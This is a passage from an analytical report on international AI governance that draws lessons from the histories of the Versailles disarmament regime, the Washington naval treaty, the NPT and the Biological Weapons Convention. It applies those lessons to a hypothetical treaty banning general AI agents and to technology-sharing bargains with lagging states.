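The German navy evaded the submarine ban through the Netherlands. In 1922, with the navy's support, Krupp and other German shipbuilders set up a design office in The Hague, the Ingenieurskantoor voor Scheepsbouw. It designed submarines for foreign customers, and shipyards in the Netherlands, Finland and Spain built them. German officers and engineers helped with the trials. One boat built in Spain and another in Finland became the models for the first German submarines of the 1930s. As a Dutch company selling drawings to Finland, the office could argue that it had not broken the treaty's submarine article.

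Krupp also acquired a large stake in Bofors, a Swedish arms maker, partly in exchange for patents and licences. Krupp's gun designers could continue work in Sweden that the treaty restricted in Germany. Historians usually trace the 88-millimetre anti-aircraft gun, one of Germany's best-known weapons of the Second World War, to designers who had worked in Sweden.

The treaty did not mention military rockets, which few officers took seriously in 1919. The German army began studying them around 1930 and in 1932 hired Wernher von Braun, a 20-year-old student. Two of his rockets climbed about two kilometres in December 1934. Ten years later, his V-2 missiles were hitting London and Antwerp. The limits on heavy artillery probably made rockets somewhat more attractive. But the army was already building illegal tanks, so it probably did not need a legal loophole to start work on rockets.

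The limits also shaped the weapons Germany built legally. New German armoured ships could displace no more than 10,000 tons, so designers saved weight with welded hulls and other methods and used it for guns and armour. The first of these "pocket battleships", launched in 1931, had about as much firepower as a much larger ship. A tool-only treaty might similarly lead developers to work hard on the most capable system that still counted as a tool.

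### What the inspectors could and could not find

The Office of the Historian's *Section IV.—Inter-Allied Commissions of Control (Art. 203 to 210)* shows that the inspectors had broad powers on paper. Separate commissions for the army, navy and aviation could go anywhere in Germany as often as they liked. Germany had to give them documents, provide labour to destroy its weapons and pay their expenses, which came to about 28.8 million gold marks. The military commission alone cost about 3.1 million a year, less than Lipetsk cost in 1929.

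The inspectors were effective at removing weapons they could count, and supervised the destruction of tens of thousands of guns and millions of rifles. They found it harder to judge whether the small remaining army was designed to expand into a large one. In 1926 the Allies ruled that sergeants and other non-commissioned officers could make up no more than a quarter of the enlisted men, since an army with many potential instructors can expand quickly. The Office of the Historian's *Chapter I.—Effectives and cadres of the German Army* notes that in March 1931 Allied ambassadors were still dissatisfied with the army's size and organisation.

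Germany also obstructed the inspections, which largely stopped in 1923 after French and Belgian troops occupied the Ruhr, Germany's industrial heartland, over unpaid reparations. In 1924 the Allies gave Germany 30 days to accept a new general inspection of three or four months, in a note that TIME called "a virtual ultimatum". The inspection's results were bad enough that the Allies kept their troops in Cologne a year longer than planned.

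The pressure seems to have had some effect. In June 1925 more than a hundred points were in dispute, and by December 1926 the two sides had settled more than half of them, according to the Office of the Historian's *Section V.—General articles (Art. 211 to 213)*. The Allies could shorten or prolong an unpopular occupation, so they did not have to devise a new penalty after each violation.

The military commission concluded in its final report, in January 1927, that Germany "has never disarmed, has never had the intention of disarming". The first claim was an exaggeration, since Germany had lost most of its weapons and nearly all its soldiers, but the second was true of the army's leaders. Inspections within Germany could not have found the army's secret flying school at Lipetsk, which was in the Soviet Union.

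### The scandal of December 1926

The owner of Junkers, who had lost heavily in Russia, leaked details of the programme to members of the Reichstag, the German parliament. On 3 December 1926 the Manchester Guardian reported that German-funded plants in Russia were shipping munitions to the German army. On 16 December Philipp Scheidemann, a Social Democrat and former head of government, told the Reichstag about the army's secret office for Russia, its cover companies, the Junkers contract and three ships that had carried munitions from Leningrad to Stettin. The government lost a vote of confidence the next day.

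The disclosures changed little. According to the preface to Speidel's memoir, the chancellor denied them, and the debate turned into a quarrel between Social Democrats and Communists over whether Soviet shells were killing German workers. The military work in Russia paused, then resumed and expanded. Later whistleblowers fared worse. In 1931 a German court sent the editor Carl von Ossietzky to prison for publishing an article that hinted at the flying school.

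It is unclear how many German ministers knew about the army's work in Russia. In *Sowing the Wind*, Johnson calls the government largely ignorant of it. According to the preface to Speidel's memoir, the chancellors, defence ministers and foreign ministers of the period all knew. Both accounts could be roughly right if a few ministers kept the secret from their colleagues. Chancellor Joseph Wirth authorised a meeting between Seeckt and a Soviet negotiator in 1922, and according to Johnson's later paper, the foreign minister, Gustav Stresemann, approved resuming the work after the scandals. A state that suspects its rival of cheating may therefore get honest denials from officials who know nothing.

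### Why the Allies did little

On 12 December 1926, nine days after the Guardian's article, the main Allied governments and Germany agreed in Geneva to withdraw the military inspectors at the end of January. The Allies had been moving towards this for more than a year. Germany had accepted its western borders in the Locarno agreements of October 1925, and a confrontation over some airfields in Russia would have put that settlement at risk.

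Britain and France also wanted different things. By 1927 British leaders regarded Germany as a possible partner, while the French saw it as a future enemy. British planners had reluctantly drawn up contingency plans for a war against France. France was not strong enough to act alone, and its occupation of the Ruhr had gone badly. The United States had rejected the treaty and took little interest. British and American companies wanted to do business in both Germany and Russia.

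The Allies' inaction was also easier to defend at the time than it looks now. A school that trained about 15 fighter pilots a year did not threaten the French army. Each violation was too small to justify an occupation or a war, and the Allies had prepared no smaller punishment.

After the inspectors left, the Council of the League of Nations could order an investigation in Germany by majority vote. The League had already drawn up detailed rules for such investigations, with broad rights of entry and search, but it never used them on Germany, which by then had a seat on the Council. The only case under these rules concerned Hungary. In January 1928, Austrian customs officers stopped five railway wagons from Italy carrying machine-gun parts labelled "machine parts". The Council could not find out where the parts were going and only expressed regret.

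### Open rearmament

Adolf Hitler became chancellor in January 1933 and pulled Germany out of the world disarmament conference in Geneva that October. The sites in Russia closed the same year because he no longer thought it necessary to hide the work abroad. *Albatros- und Heinkel-Flugzeuge bei der Fliegerschule der Reichswehr in Lipezk* (Korrell, 2007) dates the Germans' departure from Lipetsk to 12 October.

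On 16 March 1935 Hitler brought back conscription and announced an army of 36 divisions. The League Council condemned Germany in April but took no further action. In June Britain separately signed the Anglo-German Naval Agreement, which allowed Germany a fleet with 35% of the tonnage of the British and dominion fleets. For submarines the limit was 45%, although Versailles still banned Germany from having any. Germany commissioned its first new submarine eleven days after the agreement, having prepared the parts in advance.

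Britain had a reasonable argument for the agreement, because a limit Germany accepted seemed better than a ban it ignored. But the agreement rewarded the violation and divided Britain from France. As late as 1938, British naval leaders withheld basic technical information about the German navy from the French, arguing that sharing it would break faith with Berlin. Germany renounced the agreement in April 1939.

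Germany built most of the army it took to war in 1939 through open rearmament. In June 1933 its leaders agreed to spend 35 billion Reichsmarks on rearmament over eight years, which is more than four billion a year, or about a thousand times the annual cost of Lipetsk at its peak.

| | Prepared before 1933 | Built after Hitler took power |
|---|---|---|
| Army | 100,000 men and plans for 21 divisions | Three times as many men within two years, then 36 planned divisions |
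| Air force | About 120 fighter pilots from Lipetsk and dozens of prototypes | An official air force from 1935 and thousands of aircraft |
| Tanks | Prototypes and a small group of trained officers | Mass production and whole armoured divisions |
| Submarines | Designs and test boats built abroad | A German fleet from June 1935 |

Johnson argues that Hitler could not have launched his wars without the technical results of the work in Russia. The University of Notre Dame's *Historian offers first deep dive into secret German-Soviet alliance*, an article about his book, repeats the claim that only the secret partnership made such fast military growth possible. The claim is plausible for people and methods, because a new air force needs instructors before it can train anyone else, and officers who had spent years experimenting with tanks knew what to order. It is less plausible for some weapons.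 The first German tank to enter mass production owed a good deal to a small British vehicle, the Carden-Loyd, and the gas research contributed little to the way Germany fought.

Lawful industry also helped Germany rearm. The Allies let Germany build civilian aircraft again from 1922, which kept factories and pilots busy, and the early Luftwaffe used a version of the Junkers Ju 52 airliner as a bomber. Without Lipetsk, Germany would probably have rearmed a few years later. That delay might have mattered a lot, because Britain and France only began to rearm seriously in the second half of the 1930s.

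Germany could not legally own large numbers of tanks or warplanes, so it secretly built a few prototypes, learned from them and moved on. Johnson thinks this let it keep up with foreign technology at a fraction of what other armies spent.

When Hitler sent troops into the demilitarised Rhineland in March 1936, the head of the French army estimated that France would need about a year to prepare a response and advised against using force. He wrongly believed that the German army was already the strongest in Europe.

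### Why Germany cheated

The treaty's military section, in the Harvard Law School Library's *Versailles Treaty, Part V*, opens by saying that Germany must disarm to make possible "a general limitation of the armaments of all nations". In 1919 the German delegation had offered to accept the section's main ideas, including the end of conscription, if Germany could join the League at once as an equal and the other powers followed within two years. The Allies replied that Germany had to disarm first.

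The other powers never followed Germany in disarming, apart from some limits on warships. The League's work on general disarmament had stalled by 1923, and the world conference did not open until 1932. This broken promise mainly weakened enforcement, because it is awkward to punish a country for having weapons that you had yourself promised to limit. But it cannot explain why the cheating began. Seeckt was seeking Soviet help in 1919 and 1920, before anyone could have known whether the Allies would disarm.

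Fear of its neighbours explains some of the timing of Germany's evasion. When French and Belgian troops marched into the Ruhr in 1923, the German army could do nothing to stop them. It ordered 100 aircraft from the Dutch company Fokker, but the crisis was over before they arrived. The army then needed somewhere to fly them, which led it to Lipetsk. According to the preface to Speidel's memoir, the mere possibility of a German-Soviet alliance may also have discouraged Poland from attacking during the crisis, though nobody can prove this.

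Seeckt wanted more than safety, however. In a 1922 memorandum, he called Poland's existence "intolerable" and wrote that it would disappear with German help. Ulrich von Brockdorff-Rantzau, who was about to become ambassador in Moscow, disagreed with Seeckt's methods and warned that even the appearance of military ties with Russia would push Britain back towards France. He seems to have come round to Seeckt's view after taking the post.

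Resentment of the imposed peace made evasion easier. Germany's negotiators had little choice about the terms, and many Germans who would never have supported an attack on Poland saw little wrong with evading the limits.

The demand for parity is the hardest motive to test. In December 1932 the other powers accepted that Germany should have equal rights in armaments, and ten months later Germany left the disarmament conference. Hitler had taken power in between and wanted far more than parity, so the departure doesn't prove that earlier governments had used parity only as an excuse. An offer of equal limits in 1925 might have satisfied the civilian politicians, though probably not Seeckt.

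### How well does the comparison fit?

The biggest difference between Versailles and a tool-only treaty is that Versailles bound only one side. Germany had to give up tanks while France kept thousands, and German officers could see what they were missing. Under a tool-only treaty, both China and the United States would give up general agents. A laggard might still resent the leader's better tools and chips, but it would gain a legal limit on its stronger rival, which Germany never got. It could also inspect the leader. Germany had no right to inspect anyone, so it did not lose any information about France when it cheated.

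A state lagging in AI would also have negotiated its treaty's terms and could lawfully withdraw if they turned out badly. The Treaty of Versailles had no withdrawal clause, so Germany, unhappy with its terms, could only obey, ask for changes or break the rules.

Germany was also technologically advanced. It led the world in chemical weapons and had some of the best aircraft designers, but the treaty held it below what its industry could do. It was trying to regain weapons that other armies already owned and displayed at manoeuvres. A lagging state that secretly built a general agent, by contrast, might be attempting something nobody had done before, with fewer chips than its rival. In this respect, Germany was more like a leading state that had accepted a ban and later wanted its old technology back.

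German generals in 1925 also ran no risk that their tanks would act on their own. A government that sees even a 15% chance of losing control of an AI agent has a reason for restraint that they lacked, so a lagging state would probably be less tempted to defect than Germany was.

The evidence on enforcement applies better to an AI treaty. Inspectors with the right to go anywhere in Germany missed the most important work because it was in Russia, and a state that wanted to hide an AI project could also look for a host outside the treaty. MIRI's draft agreement would track chips from the factory, which should make them harder to move abroad secretly than pilots and blueprints were, provided that the host cannot make its own chips. The Allies' weak response also suggests that enforcement could be weak in a treaty whose members trade with each other and disagree about the danger. A tool-only treaty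 might do better if its members agreed in advance on modest penalties for modest violations.

AI would be harder to police in one respect, because a violator could scale up much faster. Germany's secret work produced some prototypes and a few hundred trained people, and Hitler then needed six years of visible production to turn these into the forces that invaded Poland. Britain and France could see this happening and had several chances to intervene. A state that had secretly trained one working agent could copy it to every data centre it already ran for permitted tools, perhaps within days.

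## How have other treaties with unequal limits fared?

Unequal treaties have lasted when the states with the lower limits had other reasons to stay, such as an ally's protection or a rival bound by the same rule. Japan stayed for almost fifteen years in a treaty that allowed it a smaller navy than America's, then withdrew lawfully. Only one state has announced its withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which recognises five nuclear powers and forbids its other members to have nuclear weapons. The largest known breach of a modern arms treaty was of one with equal limits, the Biological Weapons Convention.

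### What Japan accepted in 1922

After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan were all building battleships they could hardly afford. At a conference in Washington in November 1921, the American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, proposed that they stop, scrap many of the ships they had and fix the sizes of their fleets by ratio. The resulting treaty, printed in *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (Foreign Relations of the United States, 1922), limited capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers) and aircraft carriers.

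| | Capital ships (tons) | Share of the American limit | Carriers (tons) |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 525,000 | 100% | 135,000 |
| Britain | 525,000 | 100% | 135,000 |
| Japan | 315,000 | 60% | 81,000 |
| France and Italy, each | 175,000 | 33% | 60,000 |

With a few exceptions, no member could start building a capital ship for ten years. The treaty provided no inspectors. Members told each other when they laid a ship's keel and how large the ship would be.

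Japan's naval planners wanted 70% of American strength because they assumed that a fleet attacking across the Pacific needed to be at least 1.5 times as strong as the defending fleet. If Japan had 70%, the American fleet would be 1.43 times as strong as Japan's, which was below that threshold. If Japan had only 60%, the American fleet would be 1.67 times as strong and could attack.

Japan accepted 60% in return for a freeze on fortifications and naval bases on many Pacific islands, including Guam and the Philippines. An American fleet with no well-equipped base near Japan would arrive weaker, which partly made up for Japan's smaller fleet. A history from the U.S. Naval Institute treats this exchange as central to the bargain. It also notes that American code-breakers were reading Japanese cables, so Hughes had a good idea of what Tokyo would accept.

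Japan also had financial reasons to accept the treaty. Admiral Kato Tomosaburo, the navy minister who led Japan's delegation, pointed out that only the United States could lend Japan what it needed, and that Japan could not keep up if America went on building. Oh (2025), in *Japan’s Status-Driven Restraint Despite Racial Humiliation, 1921–1936*, reports that armaments fell from 47.8% of Japanese government spending in 1920 to 28.4% in 1930. The treaty also stopped the Americans from building the larger fleet they had planned, though Congress might never have paid for all of it.

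Oh gives more weight to rank. Japan's leaders wanted a place beside the Western powers and hoped to lose their reputation for militarism. They were willing to accept a smaller navy in return for being one of the three countries that set the rules.

### How the treaty's opponents won

Vice Admiral Kato Kanji, the Washington treaty's fiercest Japanese critic, declared "war with America starts today!" when his government accepted a limit of 60%. He regarded an equal navy as Japan's sovereign right and 70% as a concession. For years he was in the minority, and in 1928 a Japanese navy committee reported that most of the navy's officers thought the treaty had benefited Japan.

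The argument became much more bitter in 1930, when a conference in London extended the limits to smaller warships. Japan got 69.75% of American strength in these ships overall, but only about 60% in heavy cruisers, the type both navies valued most. The United States agreed to build its cruisers slowly, so Japan's ratio would be 72.2% in 1935 and decline afterward. Kato Kanji, by then chief of the naval staff, tried to get the emperor to block the treaty. According to the National Diet Library's *London Naval Conference*, his attempt led to the navy's claim that signing the treaty had violated the emperor's right of supreme command.

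The public supported the government at first, and a crowd in Tokyo cheered the returning negotiators. But an ultranationalist shot the prime minister, Hamaguchi Osachi, later that year, and Hamaguchi died in 1931. The Great Depression then discredited the politicians who had defended both tight budgets and naval limits. Young officers murdered another prime minister, Inukai Tsuyoshi, in May 1932, and received light sentences and much public sympathy. In 1933 and 1934 the navy minister, Osumi Mineo, forced out the senior officers who supported the treaty.

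On 29 December 1934, Japan gave notice that it would end the treaty. The treaty ran until the end of 1936 and required two years' notice, so Japan acted almost as late as it could while still ending it at the first opportunity. In *The Japanese Ambassador (Saito) to the Secretary of State*, Saito explained that Japan wanted to end the ratio system and abolish or severely limit "aggressive war vessels". Hull, the American secretary of state, replied in *Press Release Issued by the Department of State, December 29, 1934* that countries should have equal security, which did not require equal armaments.

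Japan had proposed a common upper limit for all three navies. Its chief negotiator, Matsudaira Tsuneo, said privately that Japan would never build up to that limit if the others accepted parity in principle, according to a U.S. Department of State record. This suggests that Japan cared more about the right to an equal navy than about building one. But Matsudaira also refused to promise that Japan would stay below the limit, calling such a promise a disguised ratio, and the navy was already planning the Yamato, a battleship almost twice the size the treaty allowed.

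### Status, expansion or domestic politics?

Historians and political scientists disagree about how much the inferior ratio itself led Japan to leave the treaty. Rohan Mukherjee's book *Ascending Order* emphasizes the injury to Japan's status. Its chapter *Japan and the Washington System in the Interwar Period* (2022) identifies the American immigration law of 1924, which barred Japanese immigrants, as the turning point. The law convinced many Japanese moderates that the West would never treat them as equals and strengthened the treaty's opponents.

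Oh objects that the dates do not fit. The Western powers had already rejected Japan's proposal for a racial equality clause in 1919, three years before Japan signed. After the 1924 immigration law, Japan still negotiated in good faith at Geneva in 1927 and accepted new limits in 1930. This is a strong objection, although resentment can build for years before it affects policy. In 1934 Matsudaira told an American diplomat that the law was the real cause of Japanese hostility to the ratio. President Roosevelt dismissed this as a smoke screen.

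Expansion in China fits the dates better. The Japanese army seized Manchuria in September 1931, and the American navy was the force most likely to obstruct further conquests. Grew (1934) warned in *The Ambassador in Japan (Grew) to the Secretary of State* that Japanese nationalists wanted to dominate China and much of Southeast Asia, and that the armed forces might act without the government's consent. He also noticed that the Japanese press contradicted itself by claiming both that Japan could not defend its shores without parity and that its navy could already beat America's. If the second claim was true, Japan wanted parity for something other than defence.

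Domestic politics probably mattered most, because it determined whether anyone could still refuse the armed forces' demands. The men who had considered the ratio an acceptable concession were dead, dismissed or frightened. The National Interest's *The Washington Conference 100 Years Later* recounts that Takahashi Korekiyo, the finance minister, still opposed large increases in naval spending as the treaties lapsed, and that rebel soldiers killed him in February 1936. The ratio gave the hardliners their best slogan. Offering parity in 1930, when moderates still ran the navy, might have deprived them of it, but by 1934 it would probably have been too late.

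Fearon's account of shifting power explains some of the timing of Japan's exit. The United States had not built all the ships the treaties allowed, so Japan's actual share was higher than its treaty share. In 1934 Congress authorised more than a hundred new ships, which would have brought the American fleet up to its limits and reduced Japan's share. Japan therefore left when its relative position was about as good as it would get.

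Leaving the naval treaties made Japan's position worse. Hamaguchi had warned in 1930 that Japan would lose an arms race. Grew later expected Japan to compromise because it could not afford a race, with about 47% of its 1935–36 budget already going to the army and navy. Japan did not compromise, but Grew was right that it could not afford the race. By 1941 Japanese planners expected their fleet to fall from about 70% of American strength to about 30% by 1944, which was one reason to attack at once.

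Unlike Germany, Japan mostly complied until it could leave lawfully. It built some cruisers heavier than the treaty allowed, but it did not secretly build battleships. It focused on weapons the treaty did not restrict, such as better torpedoes, submarines and naval aircraft.

### Who refused, left or cheated under the nuclear treaty

The NPT opened for signature in 1968 and has 190 members by Finke's count. It is more unequal than the Washington treaty because it gives most members a limit of zero. It recognises five states as nuclear powers because they had exploded a nuclear device before 1967: the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. All other members promise never to acquire nuclear weapons and accept inspections of their nuclear material. In return, they may use nuclear power, and the five promise to negotiate towards disarmament.

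India refused to sign the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and called it discriminatory, because it barred other countries from acquiring the bomb without requiring the five recognized nuclear powers to disarm. India's more immediate worry was China, which had defeated it in a border war in 1962 and tested a bomb in 1964. The treaty would have made China's advantage permanent. India sought security guarantees from the great powers but got none it trusted. It tested a nuclear device that it described as peaceful in 1974, and openly tested weapons in 1998.

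India's refusal to join the NPT is the closest nuclear parallel to the fear of lock-in. Pakistan would not sign unless India did, and tested its own weapons a few weeks after India in 1998. Israel, which most experts believe has had nuclear weapons since the 1960s, never signed either. Because none of the three joined the treaty, none of them violated it, so counting only violations by members makes the treaty look more successful than it was.

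North Korea joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985. In 1992 inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) found that its account of its plutonium did not match their samples. When they asked to see two suspected waste sites, North Korea announced that it would withdraw from the treaty, but it suspended the withdrawal a day before it was due to take effect. In January 2003 it withdrew, blaming American hostility and an IAEA resolution. Many members do not accept that the withdrawal was valid. North Korea tested a bomb in 2006.

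North Korea had fallen far behind South Korea economically, and around 1990 it lost much of its support from Moscow. It could not match South Korean and American conventional forces, and nuclear weapons, which the Non-Proliferation Treaty forbade it to build, were cheaper than trying. A state behind in AI tools might reason in much the same way, though North Korea was trying to deter its enemies rather than overtake them.

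Iraq violated the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty without leaving it. It joined in 1969 and let inspectors visit the nuclear material it had declared. After Israel bombed one of its reactors in 1981, Iraq expanded a secret programme to enrich uranium, some of it in buildings at the same complex the inspectors were visiting. The inspectors had no practical way to check those buildings. The scale of the programme became clear only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991. The IAEA responded with stronger inspection rules, the Additional Protocol, which members may choose to accept.

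The IAEA has formally found six states in breach of their inspection agreements: Iraq, Romania, North Korea, Libya, Iran and Syria. That is about 3% of the members without recognised nuclear weapons. This figure makes the treaty look more effective than it was, because most members could not have built a bomb. Even if all six belonged to the group of about fifty countries that the State Department thought capable of building one, the share in breach would be about one in eight.

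Iran could become the second state to leave the NPT. Iranian lawmakers submitted a withdrawal bill in September 2026, according to *Iranian lawmakers push for NPT withdrawal, submit bill to Parliament's Presiding Board* (2026), from the Iranian state outlet Press TV. Euronews' *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026) reports that members of parliament were still discussing withdrawal in mid-November. One of them questioned the treaty's relevance after the attacks on Iran's nuclear sites. A treaty is worth much less to a member if membership doesn't prevent such attacks. Inkstick's *Will Iran Ditch the Non-Proliferation Treaty?* (2026) describes Iran as facing this decision while at war with the United States.

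### Why most members stayed

Alliances best explain why the non-nuclear states most able to build a bomb have not done so. West Germany and Japan could both have built one, but the United States promised to defend them. When American protection looked weaker around 1970, South Korea and Taiwan, which also relied on it, began weapons programmes. The United States made both stop by threatening to withhold the support they depended on, so its protection also gave it leverage.

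The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on little in the 1960s, but both wanted to keep nuclear weapons from spreading. The Soviet Union controlled the warheads it stationed in Eastern Europe. An AI treaty would depend on similar agreement between the United States and China on restricting other states, and no stronger power could make either of them comply.

Cost kept some states from building nuclear weapons. Sweden, for example, gave up its weapons research in the 1960s partly because a bomb would have taken money from its conventional forces. But cost cannot explain much by itself, because North Korea and Pakistan built bombs despite being poor.

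Norms are harder to measure. Governments that pursue nuclear weapons usually hide the work or call it peaceful, which suggests that they expect admitting it to harm them, though they may fear sanctions more than disapproval. Finke thinks governments accepted unusually intrusive inspections because they believed nuclear war was a real danger. President Kennedy reportedly put the chance of war during the Cuban missile crisis at one in three or higher.

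Besides catching cheats, inspections let a country confirm that its neighbours are not building a bomb, which is often what it most wants to know. For most members, the feared rival is another state without nuclear weapons, which has the same limit of zero. Argentina and Brazil opened their nuclear sites to each other in the early 1990s before joining the NPT. So although the treaty is very unequal between the five recognised nuclear powers and the rest, it is equal between most pairs of neighbours. As a laggard in AI, China would have the leader as its main rival, so an AI treaty would lack this source of stability unless its ban on agents clearly bound the leader too.

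The high rate of compliance may also be weak evidence that the treaty works. In 1996 the political scientists George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued that states mostly sign agreements that require what they would have done anyway. Many NPT members never wanted a bomb. Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to correct for this in a 2016 study and still found that members were less likely to pursue nuclear weapons. But statistics cannot fully separate the treaty's effect from that of the alliances and pressure that came with it.

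### An equal ban that the Soviet Union broke

The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975, forbids every member to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons. It exempts no members and has no inspectors. The Soviet Union, one of the three governments that kept the treaty's official documents, began a huge expansion of its biological weapons programme at almost the same time.

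Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, which posed as a civilian maker of vaccines and medicines. The whole programme employed tens of thousands of people and worked on diseases including anthrax, plague and smallpox. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The government blamed contaminated meat. Western officials were suspicious, but they learned how large the programme was only when one of its senior scientists, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted the violation in 1992.

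One reason for the programme was that many Soviet officials thought the United States was bluffing when it gave up its biological weapons in 1969, and without inspections nobody could prove otherwise. Cheating was also easy to hide, because a fermenter that makes vaccines can make germs for weapons, and it gives off nothing that a satellite can recognise.

Soviet molecular biology also trailed well behind the West's by the early 1970s, after Stalin's government had suppressed genetics for years. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a leading biochemist, helped persuade the Soviet leadership to fund genetic engineering for weapons, which also paid for research in an underfunded science. So a lagging state used a banned programme partly to catch up, even though the treaty set the same limit for all. The equal limit left the gap in the underlying technology unchanged, as a tool-only treaty would.

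The Soviet Union cheated even though the treaty set equal limits and the United States really had stopped. Large-scale cheating can therefore happen without unequal legal limits, though equality may still matter. Banning agents for the leader as well as the laggard may not be enough to prevent defection.

### What the more durable treaties had in common

The more durable agreements limited things that other states could see or measure. Battleships were visible in port, and inspectors can weigh and sample uranium, although Iraq showed that they also need access to undeclared sites. No one could verify limits on biological weapons in the same way. An AI treaty would face both situations, because a large data centre is about as conspicuous as a battleship, but a model's purpose is harder to observe.

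States with lower limits also stayed longer when they received help with their particular fear. The freeze on Pacific bases addressed Japan's worry about an American attack, and American protection addressed West Germany's fears for its security. India received nothing comparable for its worry about China. General promises worked less well. The five nuclear powers' promise to negotiate towards disarmament has annoyed other members for decades, though it has driven few of them out.

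A legal way to leave a treaty also seems to help, though the evidence is thin. Japan gave two years' notice that it was leaving, which was far less dangerous than building a fleet in secret. But North Korea withdrew only after inspectors had caught it cheating, so states that break a treaty can use the exit clause too.

These four treaties, counting Versailles, are too few to establish a general rule. They differ in their weapons, inspections, members and period, and many different rules would fit the record equally well. The NPT's 190 members are not 190 separate tests, because dozens of them depended on the same American guarantee. The record may also be skewed, since failures attract more attention than successes and undetected cheating counts as success.

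These cases are more useful for ruling out general claims than for establishing them. The NPT shows that states don't always cheat when a treaty gives them less than others, and violations of the biological convention show that equal rules aren't enough to prevent cheating. For a state like China, Japan's experience under the Washington treaty is a closer guide than that of most NPT members, because Japan was also a great power with no protector, and it faced the rival that had the higher limit. Japan stayed in the treaty while its leaders thought American goodwill was worth more than extra ships.

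AI differs from all of these weapons in ways that could help or hurt a ban. Scher (2025), in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, points out that private companies develop AI, that it has an enormous commercial market, and that many people do not yet see it as dangerous. All three would make a ban harder to keep. Scher also mentions that an uncontrollable superintelligence would endanger its own makers, and that danger would make a ban easier to keep.

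## Can sharing technology keep lagging states in the treaty?

Sharing technology could give many lagging states a good reason to stay in a tool-only treaty, but it would work worst on China, the lagging state most able to build a general agent. China already has good tools. Its biggest shortage is chips, which would help a secret project to build an agent more than almost anything else the United States could offer.

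The safest thing to share is a finished service, such as a drug-design program that runs on the leader's computers. The leader can switch it off, and its users learn little about building agents. But they would depend on the leader's goodwill, and a lagging state may want to avoid that dependence.

### How the bargain works

In a technology-sharing bargain, states that accept a ban get access to permitted technology and lose it if they break the ban. This access makes states better off under the treaty, so they have more to lose by cheating.

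The threat of losing access works only if the leader can take the technology back. A state that has downloaded a tool's weights keeps them whether it complies or cheats, so sharing them gives it no extra reason to comply.

In the earlier example, inspectors catch half of all secret projects. Suppose that half the projects they miss produce nothing, and a catastrophe would be as bad as success would be good. Cheating is then worth 0.5 × 0.5 × (0.85 − 0.15) − 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.075, so a state that values the treaty at 0.1 narrowly prefers to comply. The table shows what happens if the leader gives that state something worth another 0.1.

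| Gift | Complying is worth | Cheating is worth | Margin in favour of complying |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1 | 0.075 | 0.025 |
| A service the state loses if caught | 0.2 | 0.125 | 0.075 |
| Model weights it keeps either way | 0.2 | 0.175 | 0.025 |
| Chips it keeps either way, which raise the share of undetected projects that produce an agent from 50% to 70% | 0.2 | 0.245 | −0.045 |

The state values the chips as much as the service, but receiving them makes cheating the better choice. The service increases the advantage of complying over cheating by only half its value, because inspectors catch only half of the cheats. Sharing technology is therefore a poor substitute for inspections.

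### What could the leader share?

*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Centre for the Governance of AI, distinguishes three things that states or companies could share: the resources used to build AI, access to finished systems, and money. The table divides these further, and its ratings are rough judgements.

| What the leader shares | Value to the laggard | Can the leader cut it off? | Help with building an agent |
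|---|---|---|---|
| Finished services | High for states without an AI industry, lower for China | Yes, within minutes | Little |
| Supervised compute in another country | High | Yes, within minutes | Little, if supervision works |
| Weights of narrow tools | High | No, only later versions | Usually little |
| Chips | Very high for China | No, only later deliveries | A great deal |
| Know-how and training | Slow to pay off but lasting | No | A great deal |
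| Money | High for poor states | No, only later payments | Depends on what it buys |

Compute is easier to control when the chips stay outside the lagging state. Dennis and colleagues point out that a cloud provider can adjust or withdraw access, and could classify customers' work to check that nobody is training a forbidden model. A data centre in the lagging state is much riskier. If a government seized 100,000 H100 chips that it had received for medical research and ran them at 40% of their theoretical speed, it could complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP in about a month. That much compute is the top of Aguirre's estimate for the leading models of early 2025.

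The danger also depends on what the lagging state already has. Dennis and colleagues note that chips are of limited use without engineers and data. A data centre in a country with few AI researchers is therefore a modest risk. China already has the researchers and data, so more chips would fill its main gap.

Much of what the leader could offer is already available. Anyone can download a capable open-weight model, so access to a similar one gives a lagging state little reason to stay in the treaty. The leader would have to share tools that are clearly better than the free ones, and its companies and armed forces would be most reluctant to share those.

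The leader could instead share what its tools produce. A licence to manufacture a new medicine may be worth more to a lagging state than the program that designed it, and would not help the state build an agent. Patches for software flaws would also be useful. Dennis and colleagues give a precedent from space, where the United States shares tracking data with other governments, including China's, to prevent satellite collisions. But no American government is likely to share its best military tools with China, so China's military reason to cheat would remain.

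### Atoms for Peace and India's reactor

In December 1953 President Eisenhower proposed at the United Nations that the nuclear powers share their technology for peaceful uses. Under this programme, Atoms for Peace, the United States supplied dozens of countries with research reactors, uranium fuel and training in return for promises not to use them for weapons. The IAEA, founded in 1957, had the job of promoting nuclear energy and checking that nobody misused it.

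Article IV of the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy and commits members to the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and information. This was part of what states without nuclear weapons received for agreeing not to acquire them, although alliances and security mattered more to many of them. The right can extend to plants that enrich uranium or separate plutonium from used fuel, both of which can make material for bombs. In *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017), the political scientist Nicholas Miller quotes critics who call it a "giant loophole".

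India's case shows how a state can exploit such sharing, though its deal predated the treaty. In 1956 Canada agreed to supply a research reactor, later called CIRUS, and the United States provided the heavy water it needed to run. India promised to use the reactor only for peaceful purposes, but the deal included no inspections. India then built its own plant to separate plutonium, and in 1974 it exploded a nuclear device made with plutonium from CIRUS. India said it had kept its promise because the explosion was peaceful.

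Canada ended its nuclear cooperation with India, but India still had the plutonium, the trained staff and the CIRUS reactor, which ran until 2010. The countries that exported nuclear technology responded to the test by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which sets common conditions for exports.

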